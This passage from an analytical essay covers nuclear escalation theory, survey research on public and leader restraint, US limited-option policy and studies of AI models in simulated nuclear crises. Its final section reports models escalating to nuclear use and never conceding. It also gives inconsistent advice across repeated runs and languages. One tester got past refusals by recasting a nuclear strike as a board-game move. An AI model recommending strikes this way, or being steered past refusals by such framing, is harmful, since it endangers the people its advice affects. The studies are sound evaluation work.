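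*Nuclear Shibboleths*, an assessment of this research in the journal *International Organization*, describes the evidence for moral and social constraints as "impressive, if contested". That seems fair. Most of the evidence for restraint comes from people with some responsibility for nuclear weapons, while most of the evidence against it comes from people who have no such responsibility.

### Would a real leader choose the same way?

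People answering a survey decide in a few minutes, without advisers, and their answers harm no one. Gelpi and Assaf (2020) object that the fictional scenarios in these experiments have no real political stakes or context. In a real crisis, generals, allies and opposition politicians would argue in public about whether to use nuclear weapons, and some people would change their minds. According to CISAC's *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, Sagan and Valentino's later work found that the arguments people read in the press shift their attitudes.

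The enemies in most of these surveys also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with. Sagan declined to apply the Iranian results directly to North Korea, which has them. The surveys therefore provide little evidence about the reassurance argument, which is that people would not start a war that would ruin their own country. They are more relevant to a nuclear strike on a country like Ukraine, where restraint depends more on moral aversion because the target has no nuclear weapons.

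The war with Iran that began in 2026 is a weak test of the survey results. The United States has not used nuclear weapons in it, but it has fought mainly with air strikes and a naval blockade, so it has not had to choose between a nuclear strike and anything like 20,000 expected American deaths.

Officials in a war game have relevant experience and have to defend their choices to colleagues. But they know that nobody will die, and they may want to look level-headed in front of people who can affect their careers. A real leader might be more careful because the deaths would be real, but might also be exhausted, humiliated and afraid of being killed, and no game can reproduce that.

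In 2022 Joshua Kertzer analysed 162 pairs of experimental results, each comparing political elites with ordinary citizens, and concluded that scholars exaggerate the differences in how the two groups make decisions. Pauly and McDermott suspect that leaders may make worse decisions in some respects, because politics attracts and rewards narcissistic and overconfident people. The biases in the surveys are therefore likely to affect leaders too, but the percentages cannot be applied to them. For example, seeing a worse option might well make a president more willing to use a nuclear weapon, but the chance of the president choosing a strike could still be far below 40 per cent, the share of respondents who chose one.

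### One person and a few minutes

These biases would matter less if many people had to agree before a country used nuclear weapons. In the United States, the president alone can give the order. Officers check that it comes from the president and pass it on, but neither Congress nor the defense secretary has to consent. An officer could refuse an order that seemed illegal, but might have only minutes to decide.

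In a nuclear attack on the United States, the president might have less than ten minutes to decide whether to launch before the incoming missiles landed. A missile from Russia would take about half an hour to arrive, and one from a submarine nearby could arrive much sooner, but the military would first have to detect and confirm the attack. In his interview with Brailovska, Pauly said that Ukraine's attacks on Russian early-warning radars could make Russia prone to hasty decisions too. He also pointed out that nobody can tell whether the Oreshnik, the new missile Russia has fired at Ukraine, is carrying a nuclear warhead until it lands.

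Slovic and colleagues want more than one person to control the decision to use nuclear weapons, with time for dissent and a real non-nuclear choice on every list of options. Pauly and McDermott also propose two-person rules at every point in the chain of decision, and longer procedures for checking orders. If a president would wrongly order a strike in 5 per cent of false alarms, and a second official whose consent is required would independently agree in 20 per cent of those cases, the chance of a mistaken strike in a false alarm falls to 1 per cent. The improvement is much smaller if both people see the same faulty radar data or are equally angry.

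The usual objection to a second veto is that it would weaken deterrence by making retaliation slower and less certain. This objection is not very strong for an all-out attack. If two officials would each independently approve retaliation 90 per cent of the time, both would approve it 81 per cent of the time, and in the first calculation of the reassurance argument, a chance of retaliation of about 1 per cent was enough to deter. The objection is stronger when a country promises to use nuclear weapons to defend an ally, because rivals already doubt that promise.

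Rivals judging a nuclear threat also look at who would be making the decision. Sukin and Seitz (2026), in *Nuclear Deterrence Needs to Account for Domestic Politics*, argue that strategists assessing a state's resolve have focused too much on factors such as troop deployments and defence treaties. The decision to use a nuclear weapon would belong to a politician with a particular psychology, who may have to answer to voters. In their survey experiment, public opinion in the threatening country affected how people interpreted its nuclear signals, especially if that country was a democracy. Respondents also gave a lot of weight to the leader's psychology and ideology.

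The experiment shows how members of the public judge nuclear threats. Foreign governments with intelligence agencies may judge them differently, but they do care about leaders' personalities and politics. During the Cold War, American intelligence agencies put great effort into studying both in the Kremlin.

If Sukin and Seitz are right, the American surveys that look alarming may make American threats more believable, while leaders and voters who abhor nuclear weapons make their country's threats less believable. Jeremy Corbyn, who led Britain's opposition from 2015 to 2020, said he would never authorize the use of nuclear weapons if he became prime minister. If he had won an election, rivals would have had much less reason to fear Britain's submarines and missiles, even though the weapons would have been the same.

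## What changes in escalation models when players may not be rational?

Once players can make mistakes, an escalation model can predict only how likely a conflict is to stop at each step, not where it will stop. The usual models assume that both sides see the same steps, agree on how serious each one is, and stop when the losses from going further would outweigh the gains.

### Kahn's ladder

The American strategist Herman Kahn published the best-known model of this kind in *On Escalation* (1965). He arranged the possible stages of a conflict as a ladder of 44 rungs, from a vague crisis to "spasm or insensate war", in which both sides fire everything they have. The rungs fall into seven groups:

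| Group | Rungs | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Subcrisis manoeuvring | 1–3 | Diplomatic gestures, solemn declarations |
| Traditional crises | 4–9 | Shows of force, mobilization |
| Intense crises | 10–20 | Large conventional war, nuclear ultimatums |
| Bizarre crises | 21–25 | Local nuclear war |
| Exemplary central attacks | 26–31 | A strike on one target in the enemy's homeland, as a warning |
| Military central wars | 32–38 | Large attacks on the enemy's forces |
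| Civilian central wars | 39–44 | Attacks on cities |

Kahn did not think that every conflict would climb the ladder in order. In his text, reproduced in the Baloogan Campaign wiki's *Kahn's Escalation Ladder*, he called the ladder a "scenario generator" and compared it to a lift in a department store with seven floors, each offering several options. He wanted to show that governments had many choices between a protest and the destruction of both countries. Researchers now also use the ladder to score the behaviour of AI models in simulated crises.

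An escalation ladder with many rungs gives leaders many places to stop, but a stopping place works only if both sides recognize it. Kahn placed rung 15, "barely nuclear war", below the threshold of deliberate nuclear use. It covers cases such as a nuclear weapon used by accident in a tense crisis. Even if the country that fired the weapon agreed with Kahn, the country it hit might think that nuclear war had started.

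### Firebreaks and escalation dominance

Strategists call the clearest stopping places firebreaks, after the strips of bare ground that keep a forest fire from spreading. The widest separates conventional from nuclear weapons. Schelling thought such limits hold because they are simple. Two enemies who cannot talk to each other can still notice that nobody has used a nuclear weapon, but a limit of three small nuclear weapons would be much harder to agree on without talking.

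Even a line on a map can fail to prevent escalation if the two sides interpret it differently. In October 1950, during the Korean War, China warned through the Indian ambassador in Beijing that it would fight if American troops entered North Korea. American officials thought China was bluffing. Their troops crossed the border and within weeks were fighting a large Chinese army.

A second idea, escalation dominance, explains why a losing side might choose not to escalate. If one side is stronger at the next step, the other has no reason to take it. Suppose B is losing a conventional war to A and would suffer a loss of 50 by accepting defeat. B could use a few nuclear weapons instead, but if A would respond in kind and win at that level too, B's loss would rise to 200, so B accepts defeat.

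This works only if B knows that A would answer. If B thinks there is only a 20 per cent chance that A would, and that A would otherwise give up, B's expected loss from using the weapons is 40, and B uses them despite A's superiority at the next step.

The United States could outdo North Vietnam at every level of violence. From 1965 it bombed the country in gradually increasing steps, expecting its leaders to give in, but they did not. They cared far more about the outcome than the Americans did, and they doubted that the Americans would use their full strength. North Vietnam's leaders may have been rational, so dominance may fail even against rational opponents. Kahn observed that the side less afraid of all-out war has some dominance for that reason alone, so a reckless leader can have the advantage over a stronger and more sensible one.

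### Players who make mistakes

In an ordinary game-theoretic model, a player who would lose by escalating never does so, whether the loss is 5 units or 5,000. Quantal response models, which the economists Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced in 1995, instead give each option a probability. Players usually choose the better option but sometimes choose a worse one, and they make a mistake less often when it would lose them more. Each player also knows that the others make mistakes and allows for this.

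With two options, the most common version gives the probability of escalating as

1 / (1 + *e*^(*λd*))

Here *d* is the disadvantage of escalating compared with stopping, and *λ* is the player's precision. A player with a precision of zero might as well toss a coin. As precision rises, the player comes closer to the perfectly rational player of the ordinary models. The last column of this table assumes that a player faces the same choice ten times and that the mistakes are independent:

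| Disadvantage of escalating | Precision | Chance of escalating once | Chance of escalating at least once in ten decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 | 0.7% | 6.5% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 7.6% | 55% |
| 10 | 1 | 0.005% | 0.05% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.7% | 6.5% |

Two leaders with precisions of 1 and 0.5 both know that escalating is the worse option. Over ten decisions, though, the first will probably never escalate, while the second probably will at least once. Exhaustion, bad intelligence or lack of time, all of which occur in a long crisis, could easily halve a leader's precision.

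The numbers also give the reassurance argument some support. If escalating carries a disadvantage of 50, even the less precise leader does it only about once in 70 billion decisions. Leaders who make random mistakes of this kind will hardly ever launch an all-out nuclear attack on a country that can strike back, because doing so is far worse for them than holding back. They are much more likely to make mistakes on the lower rungs, where an order to sink one more ship or bomb one more radar station may be only slightly worse than holding back. With a disadvantage of 1, the less precise leader gives such an order about 38 per cent of the time. Each such mistake can also make the next step look less harmful than it did at the start.

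Quantal response treats mistakes as random, whereas prospect theory predicts that leaders who are losing will err towards gambling. Adding this bias would make the results worse for a leader facing defeat and perhaps better for one content with the status quo. Nobody has measured how precise a head of government's choices are in a nuclear crisis, but the model is useful for showing how much depends on that precision, which ordinary models implicitly treat as infinite.

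### Can mistakes make deterrence work?

A victim who sometimes makes mistakes may retaliate when it would be wiser not to, which seems to solve the credibility paradox. In the air base example, retaliating would leave the victim 9,000 units worse off than holding back, but a victim with a very low precision, about 0.00024, would still retaliate around 10 per cent of the time. The attacker gains 100 if the victim holds back and loses 10,000 if it retaliates, so the strike is worth −910 on average and a rational attacker would not launch it.

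But if the attacker's precision is equally low, a disadvantage of 910 barely affects its choice, and it attacks about 44 per cent of the time. With these payoffs, changing both sides' precision equally never brings the chance of an attack below about 43 per cent. Higher precision makes the victim retaliate less often, so attacking becomes more attractive, while lower precision brings both sides closer to choosing at random.

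That figure assumes a leader so imprecise that they could barely govern, so it is not an estimate of real risk. But it shows that the appeal to irrational retaliation rests on an unstated assumption that the attacker is much more level-headed than the victim. If the attacker has a precision of 0.01, and the victim still retaliates 10 per cent of the time, the chance of an attack drops to about 1 in 9,000.

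In peacetime, it is quite plausible that the attacker would be calm and the victim furious. A government planning a surprise attack has months to think, while its victim would decide within minutes, in shock and anger. In the middle of a war, both governments may be shocked and angry. Deterrence that relies on this difference is therefore weakest when a conflict is already under way, as the objection from conflict suggests.

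### A few unreasonable opponents

Another group of models assumes that most players are rational but that an unknown few are not. McKelvey and Palfrey used one in an experiment published in 1992, in which two players took turns either to take the larger share of a growing pile of money or to pass it on. A selfish player who reasons backwards from the last turn should take the money at once, but this happened in only 37 of 662 games, and both players earned more as a result. They could explain much of the behaviour by supposing that players thought about 5 per cent of the others were altruists who always passed, which gave selfish players a reason to pass for a while too.

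In a crisis, the irrational player is more likely to be a leader who never backs down. Suppose 5 per cent of leaders are like this, and rational leaders imitate them by refusing each demand 30 per cent of the time. After one refusal, the chance that the leader will never back down is about 15 per cent. After three, it is about 66 per cent, and a rational opponent may well give way. A small share of stubborn leaders thus gives others a reason to be stubborn, and crises last longer than if everyone were known to be rational.

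Disaster happens when two leaders who never back down face each other in a crisis. If leaders were paired at random, one pair in 400 would consist of two such leaders. At the rates used earlier, a pair with at least one unreasonable leader is ten times as likely to have a crisis, so pairs in which both leaders never back down account for about one crisis in 75.

The risk of escalation over repeated decisions depends on whether any leader can make a mistake or only a few leaders are dangerous. If every leader has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly escalating at each decision, the chance that a given leader does so at least once in ten decisions is about 40 per cent, and a leader who has shown restraint nine times is as dangerous at the tenth decision as at the first. If instead 5 per cent of leaders escalate at the first opportunity and the rest never do, the chance stays at 5 per cent, and a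 leader who has shown restraint once is safe from then on. Voters and parties can try to keep dangerous people out of office, but protecting a country from the mistakes of ordinary leaders requires fewer and slower decisions.

Both sources of danger are probably present. The record of nuclear restraint since 1945 fits either model if the chance of error is small enough.

### "Credible, rational nuclear options"

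American officials are now planning for the possibility of a limited nuclear war. On 5 August 2026 Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's under secretary for policy, told a conference in Omaha that he wanted to give the president and the defense secretary "credible, rational nuclear options". The Arms Control Association (2026), an American group that favours reducing nuclear weapons, quotes this from the official transcript and reports that revised guidance on nuclear use will put more emphasis on limited strikes and on tactical weapons, which have shorter ranges and usually smaller yields.

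The Pentagon also plans to put less emphasis on "damage limitation", the long-standing requirement that American forces be able to destroy or block most of an enemy's nuclear weapons. *Pentagon wants ‘expanding options’ for nuclear weapons, officials say* (Breaking Defense, 2026) reports that Colby had "no announcement of any kind of change" to make in August, and that the review behind the guidance will stay secret. Congress must get a summary 60 days before the changes take effect, according to *DOD Officials Preview U.S. Tactical Weapons Push* (Liang, 2026). *Trump’s Finger Gets Closer to Nuclear Button* (Klippenstein, 2026) reports that Colby told the Senate in writing in September that the Pentagon was increasing the president's nuclear options.

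The case for the policy starts from the credibility paradox. Colby (2018) wrote that nobody could rationally seek a general nuclear war, because it would amount to suicide, and that America's alliances are important but matter less than its survival. A threat to destroy Russia or China over an ally is therefore hard to believe. In Omaha he said that a president whose only option was such a strike would probably refuse to order it. Other ways out of the paradox depend on the chance that a leader will act irrationally. Colby instead looks for a nuclear response that a rational president might choose.

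He is not very worried about a sudden mass attack on the United States, and thinks a regional war that turns nuclear is the greater danger. Some outside experts agree. The Center for Global Security Research (2026), part of an American nuclear weapons laboratory, summarizes an argument by the analyst Markus Garlauskas that China and North Korea have growing incentives to make limited nuclear attacks within their region, and that the United States is unprepared to fight both at once. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), a think tank that favours strong nuclear forces, argues that the ability to retaliate massively may not be enough to deter a regional attack. Admiral Richard Correll, who commands America's nuclear forces, says more varied American weapons would make adversaries less willing to use theirs.

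Two Democratic senators, Edward Markey and Jeff Merkley, asked the Pentagon in November to drop the plans. In their letter, they called tactical weapons "the gateway drug to nuclear destruction" (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *New Pentagon Strategy Embraces Potential Use of “Tactical” Nuclear Weapons*). They fear that leaders will see smaller weapons as more usable.

A quantal response model makes this fear precise. Suppose a president in a regional war can keep fighting conventionally or order a massive nuclear strike that is 20 units worse. With a precision of 0.5, the president orders the strike about once in 22,000 times. Now suppose the Pentagon adds the option of a limited nuclear strike that is only 5 units worse than fighting on. The chance that the president wrongly uses a nuclear weapon rises to 7.6 per cent, because smaller mistakes are more likely in this model.

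This has to be weighed against the attacks that the new options would deter. Suppose an adversary would use nuclear weapons first in 10 per cent of regional wars if the United States had no limited response, and in 3 per cent if it had one. With a president whose precision is 1, the new options cut the chance that either side uses a nuclear weapon from 10 per cent to about 3.7 per cent. With a president whose precision is 0.5, the chance rises slightly, to about 10.4 per cent. On these invented numbers, Colby's policy helps only if the president is clear-headed. Colby calls the options "rational nuclear options", but whether they are used rationally depends on the president, and the guidance will outlast the people who wrote it.

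### Limits that both sides have to recognize

A limited strike also has to look limited to the country it hits. Suppose the United States would gain 100 points from a successful strike that ended the war, and lose 10,000 in an all-out exchange. The argument against a first strike applies here too, because the limited strike makes sense only if planners are about 99 per cent sure that the enemy will see the limit and respect it. If refraining would mean a defeat with a loss of 1,000 points, they still have to be about 89 per cent sure. Colby wants limited options for conflicts in which America's own survival is not at stake, and those are the conflicts in which it has the least to gain from taking this risk.

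Such confidence would be hard to justify. The United States already has a low-yield warhead, the W76-2, on submarine missiles that normally carry much more powerful ones. An enemy tracking one of these missiles in flight cannot tell which kind is on board. Geography makes the problem worse, because a war over Taiwan would take place thousands of kilometres from California but next to the Chinese mainland, where many of the targets would be. Liang notes that in 2022 Colby and a co-author recommended planning limited nuclear strikes on China's defence industry as well as its troops. Washington might see this as a regional war, but on Kahn's ladder an attack on the enemy's homeland belongs to a higher group than local nuclear war.

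Colby himself identified part of the difficulty in *The Logic of America's Defense Strategy*, a speech from May 2026, when he said that an opponent fighting close to home may feel it has more at stake, including its leaders' political survival, than the Americans do. He concluded that the United States should keep its costs and risks in proportion to its interests. But an opponent with more at stake will accept a higher risk before backing down, so a response in proportion to American interests may be too weak to stop it.

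Some supporters of a bigger arsenal think the answer is dominance at the top of the escalation ladder. As the Arms Control Association describes their view, an enemy will not dare to answer a limited strike if the United States would win every larger exchange. Colby accepts that neither the United States nor China can "absolutely dominate" the other. His position is more realistic and may have a benefit. *Anticipating the Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2026), from the same association, says that giving up damage limitation could reduce certain risks. Enemies would have less reason to fear a first strike. But without dominance, a limited war stays limited only if both sides are willing to stop. Admiral Charles Richard, a former commander of American nuclear forces, said in Hudson Institute's *A Conversation with Admiral Richard* that Americans should be "far more humble" about their ability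 to control escalation.

### Reading Russia and China

Russia, China and the United States each view nuclear war differently. In *The Risks of Getting Russian and Chinese Nuclear Strategy Wrong*, Fiona Cunningham and Kristin Ven Bruusgaard (2026) stress that the Russian and Chinese approaches differ, and warn that misjudging when either country would use nuclear weapons first is itself dangerous.

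Russia openly keeps the option of using nuclear weapons first. The doctrine it adopted in November 2024 allows nuclear use against a conventional attack that critically threatens the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. It also treats an attack by a non-nuclear country with a nuclear power's support as a joint attack by both. Read literally, this could describe much of what Ukraine has done with Western missiles, so an opponent can infer little from the wording about Russia's real threshold.

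For years American analysts have argued over whether Russia would use a few nuclear weapons early in a losing war to frighten its enemies into stopping, a supposed strategy known as "escalate to de-escalate", or would wait until the state itself was in serious danger. If NATO wrongly expects early use, it might mistake ordinary preparations for the start of a strike and take steps that frighten Moscow. If it wrongly expects Russia to wait, it might assume that it has plenty of room left and push too far.

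China has promised since its first nuclear test in 1964 never to use nuclear weapons first. Cunningham and the political scientist Taylor Fravel found in a 2019 study that Chinese strategists doubted that anyone could keep a nuclear war limited, but were confident that China and the United States could avoid one. This combination is dangerous because a government that does not expect nuclear war may take greater risks with conventional weapons, and if it also thinks limited nuclear war is impossible, it may treat the first small American strike as the beginning of a large war.

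Chinese views may have changed as the arsenal has grown, and Garlauskas thinks that China is preparing for limited use. Others think the purpose of the weapons matters more than their number. Kyle Balzer and Dan Blumenthal, in a paper summarized by the Center for Global Security Research (2025), argue that American analysts have neglected the political purpose of China's build-up, which they believe is to dominate the western Pacific first. Since experts disagree about what China's leaders want from their nuclear weapons, an American president is unlikely to know the probability of a particular Chinese response to a nuclear strike to within a few per cent.

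### The missing decision

Leaders often use nuclear weapons in scenarios, but no real leader has done so since 1945. Michaels (2024), in *Politically unthinkable*, thinks this difference should embarrass scenario writers. The writers usually start after a leader has decided to use the weapons and explore what happens next. They seldom explain why the leader made a decision that real leaders have avoided through dozens of wars and crises.

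Michaels's complaint applies to both hawks and doves. Around 1980, Americans who feared a Soviet first strike focused on how many weapons would survive it, and so did Waltz in his reply. Michaels wants to know first what political quarrel would have made Soviet leaders consider such an attack.

Michaels tests a more recent scenario in the same way. In 2015 Khalid Kidwai, the retired general who had run Pakistan's nuclear planning, justified its short-range nuclear weapons by imagining an Indian attack with eight or nine armoured brigades. Michaels points out that Pakistan has a large army that could fight such a force without nuclear weapons. India would also have to consider what to do next in a hostile country of 240 million people, which is a good reason not to launch a large invasion, whatever weapons Pakistan has.

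Michaels offers three reasons why leaders have not used nuclear weapons: they fear nuclear consequences, including retaliation; they fear other consequences, such as sanctions and disgrace; and the weapons are unsuited to most political purposes, so leaders rarely consider them. The third reason helps correct the models in this section, which treat nuclear use as an option at every decision and give it some probability of being chosen. A leader who never considers a nuclear strike cannot order one in a moment of poor judgement. This is also an argument against adding limited nuclear options to the plans that officers show a president, since it would bring the weapons into discussions where they might otherwise not come up.

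Michaels concludes that a credible scenario for nuclear use has to start from circumstances considerably worse than any so far, or from some new factor. He notes that even the collapse of the Soviet Union did not lead to nuclear use. That is impressive, but Soviet leaders were not losing a war to a foreign army, and many did not want to hold the empire together by force. A nuclear power facing conquest would meet his condition. Scenario writers usually ask what happens after the first explosion. That question would then become urgent, and the answer would depend on whether leaders who had just made so extreme a decision could recognize a limit and stop.

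## Do AI models act rationally in simulated nuclear crises?

AI models often play simulated nuclear crises skilfully. But in the most detailed study they never made a concession, and in another they often gave different answers when asked the same question again. The models tested are large language models, programs such as those behind ChatGPT that learn to write from huge amounts of text.

Some people hope that a language model could give calmer advice in a nuclear crisis than a human could, because it does not get tired and cannot be killed. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, an American group that favours reducing nuclear weapons, reports that the Pentagon gave contracts to several developers of language models in 2025. The Pentagon at first wanted chatbots for administrative work, but it now also wants to use the technology in command and control. Futurism, a technology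 news site, quotes an expert who has heard commanders ask for crisis advice based on the results of war games.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) counts seven nuclear-armed states that have promised in some form to keep humans in control of decisions to use nuclear weapons. But a president who makes the final decision may base it on a forecast or list of options that a model wrote.

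### A tournament of nuclear crises

In an early test in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues found that most AI models escalated in war games between invented countries, sometimes suddenly and in rare cases to using nuclear weapons. In another test that year, Max Lamparth and colleagues found that models could be more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China.

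In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) simulated longer crises in which reputations could develop. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear superpowers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its opponent's next move. It then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 options, adapted from Kahn's ladder, ran from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a player's action with a more aggressive one, to imitate a technical failure or an officer acting without orders. The opponent saw the action but was not told it was an accident. At least one accident happened in 86 per cent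 of the games.

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and 76 per cent of the games reached threats of strategic nuclear strikes. The models differed in how far they went and in when they won:

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
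| Used tactical nuclear weapons | 86% of games | 64% | 79% |
| Threatened strategic strikes | 64% of games | 36% | 29% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war | Never | Twice, both times by accident | Once, by choice |

Nuclear threats seldom made an opponent back down, and more often led to counter-escalation. Payne counted 268 nuclear actions, from alerts upwards, where he could see the opponent's next move. The opponent de-escalated after 25 per cent of them, and after 18 per cent of those that involved nuclear use.

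Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from minimal ones to surrender. No model chose any of them in any game, even when it was losing badly. Models de-escalated only by fighting less hard, and the mildest action any of them took was to return to its starting position, which made up about 7 per cent of all actions.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's play the most. In games without a deadline, it usually signalled restraint and then acted with restraint, and its opponents learned that they could safely push further. When the scenario had a fixed last turn, GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons in every game. In one game, it held back for 18 turns and then, on the last turn, ordered a nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited to military targets in the disputed theater". The accident rule turned this into all-out nuclear war.

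These are small numbers. If GPT-5.2's six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, all six would have come in the deadline games about 3 per cent of the time. Payne also built the deadlines into particular scenarios, such as one about a regime fighting for survival, so something else in those scenarios may have caused part of the change.

### Skilful but unreasonable

The models were fairly good at choosing effective means. When the stakes were low, Claude usually did what it had announced, which made its signals believable, but it often went further than it had announced once nuclear weapons were involved. It won every game without a deadline this way. Gambling on the last turn also makes sense for a losing player, since there is no later turn in which to recover or to suffer for a damaged reputation.

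Their forecasts were weaker when they mattered most. In one game, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and took GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as a sign of weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened a strategic strike and won. Gemini once wrote that GPT-5.2's empty threats might be hiding a real attack, but still forecast only another threat. In a game against itself, Claude wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks of continued escalation" and escalated sharply on the same turn. We would call these failures of procedural rationality in a human leader, but it is harder to judge a model this way because the reasons it writes down may have little to do with what produced its choice.

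The models look worst by the standard of reasonableness, since none ever conceded anything. GPT-5.2 came closest to meeting that standard. When it played itself in a dispute over an alliance, the game lasted 40 turns without nuclear use, even though one side was slowly losing territory. Claude's game against itself reached nuclear use by turn 4 and ended on turn 7.

Payne suspects that GPT-5.2's restraint comes from its training, in which people rated its answers and may have rewarded diplomatic language. He cannot check this from outside OpenAI. If he is right, the training gave the model a preference for restraint that a deadline could override.

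The simulation's rules also limit what we can learn from it about the reassurance argument, which depends on nuclear war being worse than losing. Every game in Payne's simulation had a winner, even those that ended in all-out nuclear war. Suppose a losing player has a 20 per cent chance of winning if it launches everything and no chance otherwise. It should launch if only winning matters, but accept defeat if all-out war counts as a loss of 10,000 and defeat as a loss of 1,000, as in the earlier examples.

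The instructions also encouraged the models to be bold. They described one of the leaders as unpredictable and tolerant of risk, and one scenario included the warning that "this opportunity may not come again". Claude cited that warning as a reason to threaten a strategic strike, so its aggression came partly from following the instructions Payne wrote.

### The same question, five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* is a simpler test of whether a model gives the same advice twice. Jensen and colleagues at CSIS and Scale AI wrote 151 scenarios about nuclear policy. They turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing the country the model was advising and adding sentences that raised the pressure. They gave each of eight models every prompt five times, which produced about 380,000 answers.

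In the half of the scenarios that concerned escalation, the model had to recommend no escalation, conventional force (threatened or used), or nuclear force (threatened or used). The share of answers that recommended a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 per cent for ERNIE to 23 per cent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these were threats. Nuclear use made up less than 2 per cent of each model's recommendations, and Claude never recommended it. These results look much closer than Payne's to the caution that officials show in human war games.

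But all five answers agreed for only 43 per cent of the escalation prompts. For 24 per cent, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some answers and a non-nuclear one in others. DeepSeek did this for 42 per cent of its prompts, and 78 per cent of its nuclear recommendations came from those prompts.

An instrumentally rational adviser with fixed aims and information should give the same advice each time, unless two options are almost equally good or unpredictability would help against an opponent. These exceptions mostly do not apply here, because making a nuclear threat and not making one are rarely equally good, and the models were advising a government in private, with no opponent to fool. If a model's advice changes when nothing else does, we cannot tell which aims the advice serves, so we cannot tell whether it is a good way to achieve them.

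Inconsistent advice could also do practical harm. Suppose a model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five when asked about a certain crisis. If five officials ask separately, there is a 67 per cent chance that at least one gets that recommendation. An official who already wants to make a nuclear threat can keep asking until the model recommends one.

Some of the variation comes from how the researchers ran the test. They used a setting that leaves some randomness in each answer, and they shuffled the options every time. Models did not favor any position in the list strongly enough to explain the disagreement. The researchers did not test people, who might also contradict themselves if they saw the same crisis five times.

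A consistent adviser is not necessarily a safe one. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent model on escalation, with all five answers agreeing for 72 per cent of prompts. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use most often.

The country a model was advising affected its recommendations more than the added pressure did. On average across the models, 31 per cent of answers recommended a nuclear option for North Korea, compared with about 10 per cent for the United States. The difference could reflect bias, but it could also be sensible, since governments have different forces and policies. When the researchers reran some prompts and let models reject all the listed options, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its promise not to use nuclear weapons first.

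### A strike in English, restraint in Japanese

A change of language should not affect a rational choice if the facts and aims stay the same. In *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, Touchent (2026) tested whether it affects an AI model's choice in a simulated nuclear crisis. The model advises Alpha, a nuclear-armed country competing with Beta over a resource. Tension has already risen over nine rounds, and the model chooses only Alpha's last move. Beta has no nuclear weapons, so a nuclear launch wins the game at once and brings no retaliation. The prompt doesn't mention civilians or morality.

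Touchent gave nine models this task in four languages, 30 times for each version. Claude Sonnet 4.6 changed its choice dramatically between English and Japanese:

| Alpha's position before the last move | Launched in English | Launched in Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Losing badly | 97% | 90% |
| Level with Beta | 93% | 17% |
| Winning easily | 40% | 0% |

The language in which the model reasoned mattered most. In a further test with Alpha winning easily, Touchent told Sonnet which language to reason in. With an English prompt, it launched 93 per cent of the time when it reasoned in English and 37 per cent when it reasoned in Japanese. With a Japanese prompt and English reasoning, it launched 80 per cent of the time. The instruction to reason in English had itself raised the launch rate from 40 to 93 per cent.

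One clue to the cause is that Sonnet's written reasoning in Japanese often mentioned moral costs and millions of lives, although the prompt did not. In the original English test with Alpha winning easily, Sonnet launched in 1 of the 13 runs where it used moral words and in 11 of the 17 where it did not. Touchent suggests that Japanese texts about nuclear weapons focus more on the victims. Sonnet produced the words and the choice together, so the test cannot show that one caused the other.

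The effect is similar to how a change of wording can reverse a person's choice. Sonnet's Japanese answers are better by most people's standards, and Alpha lost nothing by showing restraint when it was already going to win. But if the model's answers take the victims into account in one language and not in another, its advice depends on the language, which is irrelevant to the crisis.

Using Japanese is not a reliable safeguard against nuclear launch. Five of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, launched in most runs regardless of language. Gemini 3.1 Pro launched less often in Japanese when Alpha was winning easily, but it launched every time in French and Portuguese.

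### One model in three tests

GPT-5.2 took part in all three studies, and the results hardly look like the work of one player:

| Test | What GPT-5.2 did |
|---|---|
| Payne's games without a deadline | Used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of games |
| Payne's games with a deadline | Used them in every game |
| Jensen and colleagues' escalation scenarios | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of answers |
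| Touchent's board game | Launched in 93–100% of runs |

Much of this difference comes from how the tests were set up. Touchent presented the choice as a move in a board game because several models, Claude Sonnet in particular, refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. He also told the models that their leaders expected them to win. Choices made in a board game are weak evidence of how a person or a model would act in a real war.

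Jensen and colleagues used more realistic scenarios but allowed only a fixed list of answers, so a model could not ask for more information, consult an ally or propose a private deal. When the researchers added "None of the above" to some prompts, models chose it in 19 per cent of the escalation answers, usually to combine the listed options or attach conditions to them.

A model also has nothing at stake in these tests. Payne suggests that this may matter in real use too, because fear helped to restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962 and a model has no such fear. The calm that makes models attractive as advisers could therefore be a weakness.

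The developers have since released newer models, which may behave differently. The later tests do not suggest a steady trend towards restraint. Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 belong to the same generation, but when Alpha and Beta were level, Opus never launched in English and Sonnet launched 93 per cent of the time. An armed force would have to test the particular model it planned to use, with the instructions and documents that model would be given.

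### How AI could affect human decisions

Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that AI could raise the risk of nuclear war by amplifying ordinary human errors, even if it never recommends a strike. In Slovic's survey about a war with Iran, respondents had explicit casualty figures and still showed psychic numbing. Better information from AI would therefore not be enough to make leaders give the victims proper weight.

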